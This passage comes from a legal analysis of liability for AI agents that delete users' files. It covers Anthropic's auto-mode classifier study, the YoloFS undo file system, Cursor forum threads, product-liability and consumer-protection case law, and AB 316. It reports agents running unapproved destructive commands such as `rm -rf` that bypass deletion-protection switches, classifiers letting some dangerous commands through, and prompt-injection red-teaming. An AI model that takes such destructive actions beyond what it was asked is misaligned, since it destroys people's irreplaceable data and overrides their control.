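| Flagged real sessions with serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested | 6.3% | 2.4% |

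The testers' results are consistent with ordinary use, where customers approve 97% of permission prompts. When the agent instead asks them to approve a whole plan, customers reject 39% of plans.

Adding human approval to the automated check would have stopped few additional dangerous commands, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. The classifier also blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved.

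Outside firms also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples for two weeks. After Anthropic made changes in response, the classifier missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Such testing before release is good evidence of reasonable care, so a provider with a similar record would be hard to sue for negligence.

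### Is the new default safe enough?

A provider with data like Anthropic's can argue that it replaced a weak safeguard with a much better one. Per 1,000 dangerous commands, switching from human approval to an automated check would prevent about 754 that people would have approved. An agent that runs without interruption may issue more commands, so the total number of dangerous ones could rise, but it would have to rise almost eightfold before the automated check let through as many as people did.

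The provider can add that few customers use manual approval as intended. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands run on the computer. If frequent prompts lead people to switch off protection entirely, a default with fewer prompts may be safer even for cautious customers.

Ruth's lawyer would point to the experiment's limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and could not lose anything they cared about. A person who sees a request to delete a folder called "Family photos" is more likely to stop than a tester who sees a technical command in a stranger's code. Ruth's session was also short, and testers caught more commands early in a session, though still only about 17%.

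The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. The people who chose auto mode before it became the default may have been more skilled or given the agent different work. The figures also cover only sessions that Anthropic's systems flagged. If those systems flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages would not show which mode causes more harm overall.

Anthropic says its figures apply specifically to Claude Code, a tool mostly for programmers. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, whereas a household may have only one copy of its photos. If Ruth's provider extended an automated check from programmers to households based on the same kind of study, she could argue that the provider never tested the check on the people most likely to suffer permanent losses. The severity scale would support her argument, since its published examples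 concern source code and business databases.

The study can also be read in a way less favourable to both defaults. The study compares two ways of deciding whether a command should run, and both are sometimes wrong. A design that let users reverse a wrong decision would do better than either. Under this reading, a provider cannot prove its default safe just by showing that it beats prompts that nearly everyone approves. It must also explain why it did not keep a recoverable copy of deleted files and stop before irreversible actions. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live business systems themselves.

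Ruth's choice of alternative also affects causation. If she argues for her old default, she has to prove she would probably have refused the deletion, and the provider will point out that only about one in seven testers refused. Her own record of refusing requests, if she has one, could rebut that. If she argues for an undo feature, she doesn't have to prove she would have read a prompt carefully, because she could have restored the photos after approving the deletion by mistake. She should therefore accept that the automated check may be an improvement and argue the provider should have combined it with undo.

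### A file system that can undo deletions

Researchers have already built a design of this kind. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for AI agents. A file system is the software a computer uses to store and retrieve files, and "YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approvals.

The team first analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved irreversible harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reported incidents. Many of the users in those incidents had turned approvals off, and others had seen a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on their files.

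YoloFS sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent deletes or changes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its working folder as though the change had happened, so it can carry on. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed, which lets the agent notice a mistake and return to an earlier state. When the task ends, the user reviews all the changes and keeps or discards them, since the agent cannot approve its own changes.

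Some actions cannot be undone. An agent that has read a password, for example, may send it elsewhere. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. The request names the file and the operation, so the user does not have to interpret a long command. The user can also set a rule that covers later attempts to open the same file, whichever command the agent uses.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten of the tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the task, but the original files were still intact and a user could have rejected the changes.

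On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. These results weaken the argument that a provider must choose between safety and convenience, although the comparison was with Claude Code's permission prompts, not auto mode.

If Ruth's agent had worked this way, the photos would still have been on her laptop when she came home, and the list of changes would have shown a deleted photo folder.

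Ruth's provider could answer that YoloFS runs only on Linux, which few households use, and that it was published in 2026, perhaps too late for a company to adopt it before her loss. But she does not need that exact system. Recycle bins are decades old, and an agent could move files to one instead of deleting them.

The provider could also fairly object that an undo feature conflicts with Ruth's request, because a recoverable file still takes up space. The agent could instead have gathered the files it wanted to delete and waited for her to confirm before removing them for good. Her disk would have stayed full until she got back, which seems minor compared with losing the photos. The delay would matter more to someone who needed the space for an overnight job, but the provider could offer that person a different setting.

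A more serious objection is that the user may approve the final list without reading it. The YoloFS tests did not measure this, because a script answered the prompts instead of people. Anthropic found that people reject whole plans far more often than individual prompts, which suggests that they pay more attention to one readable summary than to a long series of requests. This evidence is indirect, because a plan comes before the work and a list of changes comes after it. Keeping deleted files for 30 days would protect even a user who approved the list without reading it.

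The case for a safer alternative is stronger for deleted files than for most other damage caused by unreviewed actions, because a file system can be set up to restore deleted files but can't recall an email or cancel a purchase. To prevent harm from those actions, a provider would have to make the agent pause for approval first, and people might still approve without thinking.

### Is an agent a product?

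Strict product liability applies only to products. Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that American courts have usually treated software as a service, but that this may be starting to change. If a court treats Ruth's agent as a service, she loses her strict liability claims and has to prove carelessness.

The leading ruling on AI software is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, decided by a federal trial court in Florida on May 21, 2025. A mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. The judge refused to dismiss the claim and treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned defects in the app, but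 not where it concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. The alleged design defects included the lack of an age check and of a way to report problems.

That distinction helps Ruth, because her complaint is about a permission mode, which controls when a program may act, and not about anything the agent told her. The provider might argue that the delete command was text written by a model, much like a chatbot's reply. But the command expressed nothing to a reader, and it caused damage only because the surrounding software ran it.

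The ruling has limited authority. It applied Florida law at an early stage of the case, and the parties later settled on confidential terms, so no appeals court reviewed it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like this may give claimants false hope. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a broader trend of courts examining what software does and how its maker designed it, first for social media and now for AI.

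Courts in California have divided over similar arguments. In 2023, a state trial court found Facebook more like a service than a product, but didn't decide whether particular features might be products. Later that year, a federal judge in California let claims proceed over individual social media functions that resembled physical products. Ruth should therefore base her complaint on the permission mode and the missing undo feature rather than the subscription as a whole. It would also help if she had installed the provider's program on her laptop, because an installed program looks more like a product than a website does.

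### Financial loss and damaged property

Even if the agent is a product, the economic loss rule could defeat Ruth's tort claims. The rule leaves purely financial losses to contract law, where the parties can agree in advance who bears them. A claimant can still sue in tort if a product damages their other property. For example, if a faulty washing machine floods a kitchen, its owner can claim in tort for the floor but not for the machine.

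In Ruth's case, the agent is like the washing machine. Her $200 in subscription fees is the cost of a disappointing product, which is a matter for contract law. The $900 recovery bill is like the cost of repairing the floor, if the photos count as her property. Her laptop still works, so she can't easily point to any other physical damage.

Courts have not settled whether data counts as property for this purpose. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeals court held that the loss of a company's database was not a "direct physical loss" because information has no physical existence. The court was interpreting an insurance policy, but Ruth's provider would use the same reasoning. Ruth could cite *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, treated an internet domain name as property that someone can wrongfully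 take. Neither case involved a product that destroyed a consumer's personal files, so a judge could reasonably decide the question either way.

If Ruth wins that argument, she has a good claim to the $900 as a repair cost. The half of the photos she never recovered is harder to value. California law allows compensation for an object's special value to its owner if the defendant knew of that value beforehand or acted wilfully. The provider knew in general that people keep irreplaceable photos on their computers, but a court might require it to have known about Ruth's photos in particular.

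*Delta v. CrowdStrike* shows how the rule works in a much larger software dispute. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, manually reset 40,000 servers and claimed losses of over $500 million.

On May 16, 2025, a Georgia state judge ruled that Delta may try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent in releasing the update, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge also let Delta pursue its claim for computer trespass (unauthorised access to a computer) and a narrower version of its fraud claim. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, so the case will not decide whether the security software was a defective product.

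The judge was unsympathetic to Delta's attempt to avoid the economic loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes the ruling's description of Delta and CrowdStrike as "sophisticated business entities" that could have contracted out of the rule. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* adds that their contract excludes indirect losses and that CrowdStrike expects any award to be in the single-digit millions. In its filing for the quarter ended April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

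Ruth can distinguish her case on the facts. She could not negotiate her terms, and she lost files, while Delta mainly lost revenue. A trespass claim like Delta's would be weaker in her case. Delta alleges that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, and that CrowdStrike therefore had no permission to install this one. Ruth never made such a choice, and her provider's terms may allow automatic updates. A customer could argue trespass more convincingly if she had set her agent to ask first and the provider overrode that setting.

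The facts of *Cooper v. Adobe* are closer to Ruth's. Adobe's video-editing program Premiere Pro has a Clean Cache function, which frees disk space by removing temporary files. PetaPixel's *Photog Sues Adobe, Says Premiere Pro Bug Deleted Files Worth $250K* (2018) reports commercial photographer Dave Cooper's allegation that the function permanently deleted files it should not have removed. Cooper valued the lost work at $250,000 and filed a proposed class action in California.

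On October 11, 2019, a federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration but refused to dismiss the class claims, according to Mealey's *Class Claims Against Adobe Over Allegedly Deleted Files Sent To Arbitration* (2019). The court never decided whether the files were property or whether the function was defective. Cooper's professional footage also had a commercial value that Ruth's photos lack. The case is useful mainly as evidence that software makers have known for years that a function meant to free up space can destroy a customer's files.

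### Blaming the AI: California's AB 316

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and effective January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Ruth's provider therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agent deleted the photos on its own.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill to ensure accountability when AI causes harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition removes one defence but creates no new claim, so Ruth still has to prove every element of negligence or product liability.

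The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which other defences remain. A provider can dispute causation, argue that other people were at fault, and offer evidence about foreseeability.

A provider may not argue that the model acted on its own, but the exception for foreseeability could let it make a similar argument, that nobody could have foreseen the model's command. Ruth should answer that the relevant risk is the general one. A provider can foresee that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones, even if it can't predict which. Anthropic's experiment supports her answer, since 11% of clearly dangerous commands got past the automated check.

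The statute also applies to people who use AI. If Ruth's agent had erased her sister's files and her sister had sued, Ruth also could not have used the agent's autonomy as a defense. She could still have argued that she had taken reasonable care and that the provider was at fault.

### The federal AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether an AI agent is a product by classifying AI systems as products. It would create a federal product liability claim, including for defective design and failure to warn. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or limit the company's liability.

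As of early December 2026, there were no reports that either chamber had passed the bill. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Ruth cannot base a claim on it. If a later version became law, she would no longer have to argue about whether the agent is a product or a service, but she would still need to show that the law covers the loss of deleted photos.

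Congress could also replace ordinary lawsuits over AI agents, and Haykel describes two alternatives. One would give companies immunity in return for outside audits and public disclosure, and the other would compensate victims from a fund regardless of fault. Immunity would leave Ruth with her recovery bill unless the law also provided for compensation. A no-fault fund would suit her better, because proving a design defect could easily cost many times the $900 she wants back.

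## Misleading claims about safety features

Proving that a default was badly designed usually takes experts and the provider's internal records. A consumer protection claim can be simpler, because the main question is whether the provider described its product truthfully. A provider has deceived nobody if it was open about its agent's risks, but it may have exaggerated even if the agent is fairly safe. Suppose that when Ruth signed up, the product page promised that the agent "always asks before deleting anything", and that the provider left this sentence online after the update.

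### What a claimant must show

A legal claim for deception requires a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable people and that concerns something that matters to buyers, which makes it "material". California courts ask whether a significant share of the public, or of the customers a company targets, could be misled. The target group matters for agents because a programmer may know that a typed command can bypass a program's own safeguards, while few people who want to tidy a laptop know this.

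Consumers must usually also show that they relied on the statement and lost money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, does not have to prove either when it alleges deception.

| Law | What it forbids | Reliance and loss | What the claimant can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Listed deceptive practices in consumer sales | Both | Damages, restitution, an injunction, legal fees |
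| False Advertising Law | Advertising that a company knows, or should know, is untrue or misleading | Both | Restitution, an injunction |
| Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Loss always; reliance if the claim depends on deception | Restitution, an injunction |
| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practices | Neither for deception; actual or likely injury for unfairness | An injunction; money only in some proceedings |

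Ruth could recover her $900 only under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which has extra conditions. She must have bought the agent for personal, family or household use. Before claiming damages, she must notify the provider in writing, normally by certified mail, and give it 30 days to put things right. In Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026), which began the suit over Claude usage limits, the plaintiff had not yet sent this notice. Kahn therefore asked only for an injunction and fees under the act, and planned to add damages later. Ruth's letter asking the provider to preserve its records could also serve as the notice if it lists the violations.

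The act covers goods and services, and providers sometimes argue that software is neither. A magistrate judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument for Claude subscriptions in an *Order on Motion to Dismiss* on November 6, 2026. The ruling came at an early stage of the case and does not bind other judges, but it is the most relevant one for consumers who subscribe to an agent.

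Restitution under the other two California statutes is easier to pursue in state court. Since *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), federal courts in California have generally refused to award it when ordinary damages would compensate the claimant.

Ruth's main difficulty is timing, because the promise was true when she signed up and stayed true for almost ten months. She needs a sale made under a misleading description, and her latest monthly renewal is the best candidate. If the provider had already scheduled the new default when it charged her that $20, and was still advertising the old one, it sold her another month on a promise it was about to break. If it decided on the change afterwards, her claim would have to rest on its failure to tell her about the change.

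A company does not have to disclose everything, but in California a duty to disclose can arise if it conceals a fact, tells only part of the truth, or knows something important that customers cannot discover. For product defects, many courts also require that the defect create a safety hazard or affect the product's central function. Ruth would argue that the provider told only part of the truth by leaving its promise online. It is debatable whether a permission check is part of an agent's central function, though a product that acts on someone's files is hard to use without one.

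### Puffery, testable claims and half-truths

Real statements about agents include puffery, testable statements, and half-truths. Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, so it cannot support a legal claim. A testable statement can turn out to be wrong. A half-truth is literally true but omits a fact that changes its meaning.

| Statement | Subject | Likely category | Reason |
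|---|---|---|---|
| "Plans that grow with you" | Claude subscriptions | Puffery | Nobody could measure it |
| "The safest useful setup for most people" | Cursor's Auto-review mode | Borderline | Safety can be measured, but "useful" is an opinion |
| "5x or 20x more usage than Pro" | Claude Max | Testable | Buyers can compare the hours |
| "including `rm` commands" | Cursor's deletion protection | Testable | Anyone can run the command |
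| "risky ones are blocked" | Claude's auto mode | Testable | Anthropic has measured how many get through |
| "By default, terminal commands need your approval" | Cursor's agent | Half-truth at best | The recommended mode runs many commands without asking |

The last statement comes from Cursor's *Agent Security*, which describes the program's guardrails. Since May 29, 2026, the recommended default has been Auto-review, which runs commands on the user's approved list immediately and, where possible, runs others in a sandbox (a restricted environment). Sandboxed commands can still change files in the project folder. The next sentence in *Agent Security* says that users can let trusted commands run without a prompt, so Cursor could argue that anyone who reads both sentences would not be misled. But a reader would probably assume that users have to turn this on.

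Precise wording usually makes a safety claim riskier for the provider. A judge can dismiss a case over "built with safety in mind" without hearing evidence, but a jury can check a claim that names a command or gives a number. The word "safe" also means much more beside a switch that a user is deciding whether to turn on than it does in a slogan.

### Cursor's file-deletion protection

Cursor has a switch called File-Deletion Protection. According to Cursor's *Run Modes* documentation, the switch prevents the agent from automatically deleting files, "including `rm` commands". On Mac and Linux, `rm` is the standard command for deleting files.

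Cursor's support staff have described the switch differently. In the forum thread *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, a user of version 3.13 reported losing the folder's contents twice. Staff replied that the protection covers deletions through the editor's built-in tools, but that "shell commands like rm -rf bypass that protection". Agents constantly use the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

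The two descriptions cannot both be right for the same version. An earlier copy of Cursor's documentation has the same wording about `rm`, and Cursor released version 3.13 between late May and October 2026, so the two accounts probably overlapped in time. The staff member's information may have been out of date, or the documentation may describe what Cursor intended. A claimant can settle the matter by filling a folder with worthless files, turning the switch on, asking the agent to delete the folder with a shell command, and recording the screen and version number. A deletion without a prompt would prove the statement false for that version, although a later update could have changed the result.

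The same reply advised the user to choose Allowlist or Ask Every Time, modes that require approval for such commands. But Cursor had withdrawn Ask Every Time for new users on May 22. New users who want to approve every command now have to choose Allowlist and leave the list empty, which is not obvious.

In another thread, *Three confirmed agent safety failures* (2026), a user reported that an agent had deleted a file while the switch was visibly on. Staff replied that the switch works on the user's own computer but not for Cloud Agents, which run on remote machines. They added that a team account's administrator could turn on a protection that covers `rm` commands in the cloud. A claimant could use that reply to show that blocking shell deletions was technically feasible.

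Staff have also recommended the switch in broad terms. In *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, they told a user that turning it on would make the agent ask before deleting "any file". They offered this as a workaround because a related switch, External-File Protection, had a confirmed bug and failed to check deletions outside the project folder. In *Critical incident*, staff called destructive shell commands outside the project a "known issue" and gave no date for a change.

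Whether a claimant can prove fraud or only carelessness depends partly on what Cursor knew and when. An undated thread, *Delete file protection doesn't protect agent use system commands to delete files*, reports the problem on Windows and gives simple steps to reproduce it. Another user cited the thread in a July 2025 dispute, so Cursor had the report by then.

Five months later, a user posting as IAmX (2025) asked in *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation* which setting would stop the agent from deleting files without exact confirmation, and staff pointed to the Auto-Run settings. Anyone who received that answer, turned on the protection and then lost files to a shell command would have a strong case, because they asked a specific question and relied on the answer, and the company already had a report of the problem.

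Few of the people in these threads are in that position. The user who lost a folder twice may have been running Claude Code in a separate window, where Cursor's protections do not apply, so the thread is better evidence of how the switch works than of what deleted the folder. Many Cursor customers also write software for a living, which could exclude them from the Consumers Legal Remedies Act.

### Testing the claim that an automated check is safer

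Anthropic reported in August 2026 that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. A claimant would have great difficulty proving this false, because the claim is carefully limited to past tests and compares the automated check with an average user rather than an attentive one. The controlled experiment also supports the claim, and the article includes a warning that some risk remains.

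The same article makes stronger claims elsewhere. One heading reads "Auto mode prevents more harmful actions", but the evidence for it is the comparison of flagged sessions, which cannot show that the mode caused the difference. A note added on October 22 reads "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the check let through about one in nine dangerous commands in the company's own experiment.

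Anthropic could answer that nobody expects a check to be perfect and that the note explains how the feature works. That is a good answer to a programmer who read the whole article, but it is less convincing for someone who uses Claude to organise family documents. The note is at the top of what Anthropic describes as a 16-minute read, and the warning comes near the end. The warning also refers to "production infrastructure", a term most people would not associate with their photos.

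Shortening a test result can also make it misleading. For example, the 720 prompt injection attempts that all failed came from only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. At the usual 95% confidence level, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% if every attempt counted as independent evidence, or about 4% if the repetitions added almost nothing. An advertisement that summarized this result as "immune to prompt injection" would be false or at least unsupported.

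In California, private claimants have to prove that an advertising claim is false or misleading, and generally cannot win by showing only that the company had no evidence for it. The FTC, however, can require a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If Ruth's provider advertised its check as "safer than you" without having tested it, the FTC would have an easier case than she would.

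### Earlier cases on safety marketing

The closest precedent on default settings is the FTC's case against the maker of FrostWire, a free program for sharing files with strangers over the internet. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2011), the FTC accused the company of deceiving desktop users and of designing an unfair Android app.

The desktop version showed new users one folder for saved files and another for shared files. Only the shared folder had a green check mark, which suggested that files in the saved folder would stay private. But by default, the program also shared every file the user downloaded with it, including those in the saved folder. Users who found this setting and turned it off stopped sharing new downloads, but their old ones stayed shared. The FTC treated the impression these screens created as a false statement, whether or not any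 single sentence was false.

Cursor's allowlist raises a similar issue. In *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a reply to a user's complaint conceded that the list's placement and description "make it look like it works as a fallback".

FrostWire's Android setup screen had the boxes for pictures, video and other categories already ticked. A user with 200 photos who wanted to share ten had to share all 200 and then withdraw 190 one at a time. The FTC alleged that this was unfair because it was likely to cause substantial injury, users could not reasonably avoid it, and its benefits did not outweigh the harm. Safer defaults would have taken relatively little programming time. The unfairness test resembles the risk-benefit comparison in a design defect claim, but the FTC did not need to find anyone whose photos had leaked.

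FrostWire settled without admitting the allegations. Under the proposed *Stipulated Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2011), users had to select individual files before the program could share them, and the company could not prompt them to change that default. Disclosures had to be unavoidable, and the company could not contradict them elsewhere. FrostWire also had to send a fix to people running old versions. The settlement does not bind other companies, but Ruth could cite it as an example of what regulators consider adequate notice. Her provider's update did roughly the opposite by replacing a cautious default on a machine already in use.

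In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools and stadiums. Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, and set off alarms for ordinary belongings. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain school customers cancel their contracts. The case applies directly to a provider that advertises how many dangerous commands its safety check can catch. However, Evolv made its claims to institutions, and the settlement did not provide compensation for any injury.

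*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how marketing can affect an ordinary injury case. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver assistance system on when he reached down for a dropped phone. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

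The judge had rejected a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation before the trial. The victims won on defective design and failure to warn, after arguing that Tesla's marketing, including the name "Autopilot" and statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle.

Ruth could use her provider's promise in the same way, even if her consumer protection claim failed. A provider that tells people they can leave its agent unattended should foresee that they will do so. The promise would also help rebut the argument that she was careless. But the comparison is limited because *Benavides* applied Florida law to a death, and the jury still held McGee mostly responsible. A judge would be unlikely to let a jury award large punitive damages over a $900 bill unless the provider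 had knowingly deceived its customers.

### The Claude Max and Google Drive suits

*Kahn v. Anthropic* is the best recent guide to how a Californian court reads an AI company's promises, although it concerns how much customers could use an AI product rather than what the product did to their files. Anthropic sold Max plans for $100 and $200 a month, promising five or 20 times more usage than its $20 Pro plan. The multiples applied to each five-hour session. Max's weekly limits were also higher than Pro's, but not by the same multiples.

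The plaintiffs based their calculation on emails Anthropic sent to subscribers in July 2025. Pro users could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with one Claude model, and users of the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours, which is six times as much rather than 20 times. Customers received only the figures for their own plan, so none could make the comparison alone.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found the advertising plausibly misleading because people who pay by the month could reasonably take the multiples to apply to a month. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, the claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract may proceed, along with the second plaintiff Solomon Smith's claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. Tse dismissed Karl Kahn's claim under that act because Kahn had not given enough detail about personal use.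 He also dismissed the claims under the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law. The plaintiffs may amend the dismissed claims.

Part of the ruling is unhelpful to Ruth, because Tse rejected the argument that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening its limits in the middle of a billing period. If Ruth complains only that the provider changed the product, her claim could be rejected too. Her claim is stronger if she connects the change to a promise that the provider continued to advertise. Her household use of the agent, at least, should be easy to prove.

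The Google Drive suit is closer to Ruth's facts because it involves lost files. Top Class Actions (2025) reports that Devin Rose, who had paid for storage for four years, accuses Google of deleting files automatically and without warning. The plaintiff in the SuperGrok arbitration case is also named Devin Rose. Rose filed the proposed class action against Google in Los Angeles in December 2025 under the Unfair Competition Law and the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. According to Kim's (2025) Law360 article, *Google Drive Subscribers Sue Over Sudden File Deletions*, the suit alleges that Google created a misleading impression of security and hid the risk of deletion. Both accounts cover only the filing, so anyone citing the case will need to check its current status.

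Rose's complaint is mainly about an omission, which makes it harder to prove than Kahn's. Claude Max buyers can point to a number on the page where they paid. Rose has to show what Google should have added and why it had a duty to add it. If a court accepts this theory, the ruling would help customers of agent providers that promised nothing specific about deletion.

### Three ways a misleading claim helps

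A claim based on deception can avoid the economic loss rule. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), the California Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim for purely financial loss because a supplier had issued false certificates about its parts. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), it extended this reasoning to deliberate concealment, if the duty to speak exists apart from the contract and the harm goes beyond the risks the parties could reasonably have expected when they agreed to it. Claims under the consumer protection statutes generally avoid the rule as well. With either kind of claim, Ruth could seek her $900 without proving that digital photos are property. The law on careless misstatements is less settled, but the negligent misrepresentation claim in *Kahn* survived although the plaintiffs had lost only money.

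A misleading claim also weakens the provider's standard terms. Section 1668 voids limits on liability for fraud, so a $120 cap should not protect a provider that lied about its safeguards. An "as is" clause does not excuse a false statement of fact. An entire-agreement clause might block a warranty claim, but it generally does not defeat a claim that the product page misled Ruth into subscribing. Arguments that depend on fraud require more than a careless error. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act requires less, and its ban on waivers applies with or without fraud.

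The effect on the amount at stake could be larger still. Most subscribers never lose a file and so have no recovery bill to claim, but all of them may have paid too much if the provider charged more because of a safety feature that did not work. The excess is called the price premium. The California Supreme Court accepted this idea in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), where buyers of locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." objected that some parts or work came from abroad. A buyer who had paid more because of the label had lost money, even if the lock worked.

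Suppose survey respondents would pay $17 a month for Ruth's agent without the promise to ask first, instead of $20. If the promise had been false from the beginning, she could claim $3 for each of ten months, or $30. Because it became false only at the end of those ten months, she could probably claim $3 or less. Across a million subscribers, however, the $3 premium would total $36 million a year, compared with $4.5 million for the 5,000 recovery bills in the earlier example. Under this theory, a company therefore has much more reason to correct its advertising than Ruth has to sue.

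The premium is hard to measure. Experts usually ask survey participants to choose between imaginary products with different features and prices, and the two sides' experts rarely agree. Ruth's provider would argue that the safeguard had added nothing to the price, since the price stayed at $20 after the provider dropped the old default. Ruth could reply that companies seldom cut a subscription price in the week they change a feature.

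The estimated overpayment for Claude Max depends heavily on how it is calculated. A customer who paid $200 a month for 20 times Pro's usage but received six times got 30% of what was advertised, which suggests an overpayment of $140 a month. At Pro's price, however, six times the usage would cost $120, so the overpayment would be $80. Anthropic could argue for a smaller amount because longer sessions have some value of their own.

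Every buyer pays the premium, which makes the theory attractive for class actions, and a federal judge has certified a class of Tesla buyers over claims about self-driving. But the theory compensates people for slightly overpaying for a subscription, not for the worst losses. A free product usually has no premium. FrostWire's users paid nothing, so only a law that did not require a financial loss could have applied to its defaults.

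### Disclosures, reliance and known risks

Providers will usually point to a disclosure, as Anthropic did in *Kahn*, but Tse was unimpressed by an explanation "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages. A disclosure works best beside the statement it qualifies and in equally plain words. Cursor gave a clear and useful warning in an older version of *Agent Security* when it wrote that it did not consider its list of approved commands "to be a security control". A general warning that guardrails are "best-effort" does much less to correct a specific statement that a switch stops `rm` commands, because a reader would assume that the company had checked the specific statement.

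Ruth will have more trouble proving reliance. She never opened her settings, and she may not have read the product page. If a statement is material, California courts will often infer that a buyer relied on it, but normally only if the buyer saw it. The California Supreme Court held in the *Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that a plaintiff need not point to a particular advertisement if the advertising campaign was long, but few agents have been on sale long enough for that. If her claim is based on an omission, Ruth has to show that she would have noticed a proper disclosure and acted differently. She could do so with evidence that she reads the provider's emails, or that she had copied other important files when a program warned her to. A claimant who falsely claims to remember the sales page is likely to lose the whole case when the provider produces records of the pages she visited.

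The provider may also argue that the user knew the risk. A July 2025 dispute on Cursor's forum illustrates this argument. In the thread *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, Bowen demanded a refund and a free year on a more expensive plan after an agent deleted part of a web project. Other users asked whether Bowen had turned on the deletion protection, watched what the agent was doing, and kept backups. One called it a "skill issue". Bowen replied that automatic running was off, that no deletion request had appeared, and that the protection reportedly failed to stop shell commands anyway.

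General knowledge that agents make mistakes should not defeat a claim about a particular safeguard. People install smoke alarms because they know about fires, and they can still complain if the alarm does not work. But a customer who had read that shell commands bypass the protection could hardly claim to have relied on it. Ruth's provider would therefore want to know whether she had seen news reports about agents deleting files and, more importantly, whether she knew that her own agent had stopped asking.

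A customer's conduct after discovering the problem also matters. Bowen recovered the code and went on using Cursor, with more frequent backups. His continued use makes a price-premium claim for later months very difficult, because by then he knew what the subscription included, but it does not excuse a false statement made before the loss. Ruth faces the same difficulty while she keeps her account open to preserve evidence, so she should tell the provider in writing why she is still paying, or ask it to suspend the charges without deleting her records.

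## Purchases and payments the user did not approve

Since the 1970s, federal law has limited what consumers owe for unauthorised card charges and bank transfers, so a consumer who acts quickly may never need to sue. But Congress wrote these rules mainly to deal with theft, and they can be hard to apply when the user deliberately gave the agent access.

Suppose Ruth had also connected a credit card to her agent. She asks it to find a flight under $300, and it buys a $1,900 ticket while she is at work. Because she asked it only to find a flight, she can say that she authorised no purchase. If she had told it to book a flight under $300, she would have authorised a purchase, but not one at that price.

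### The merchant's refund policy

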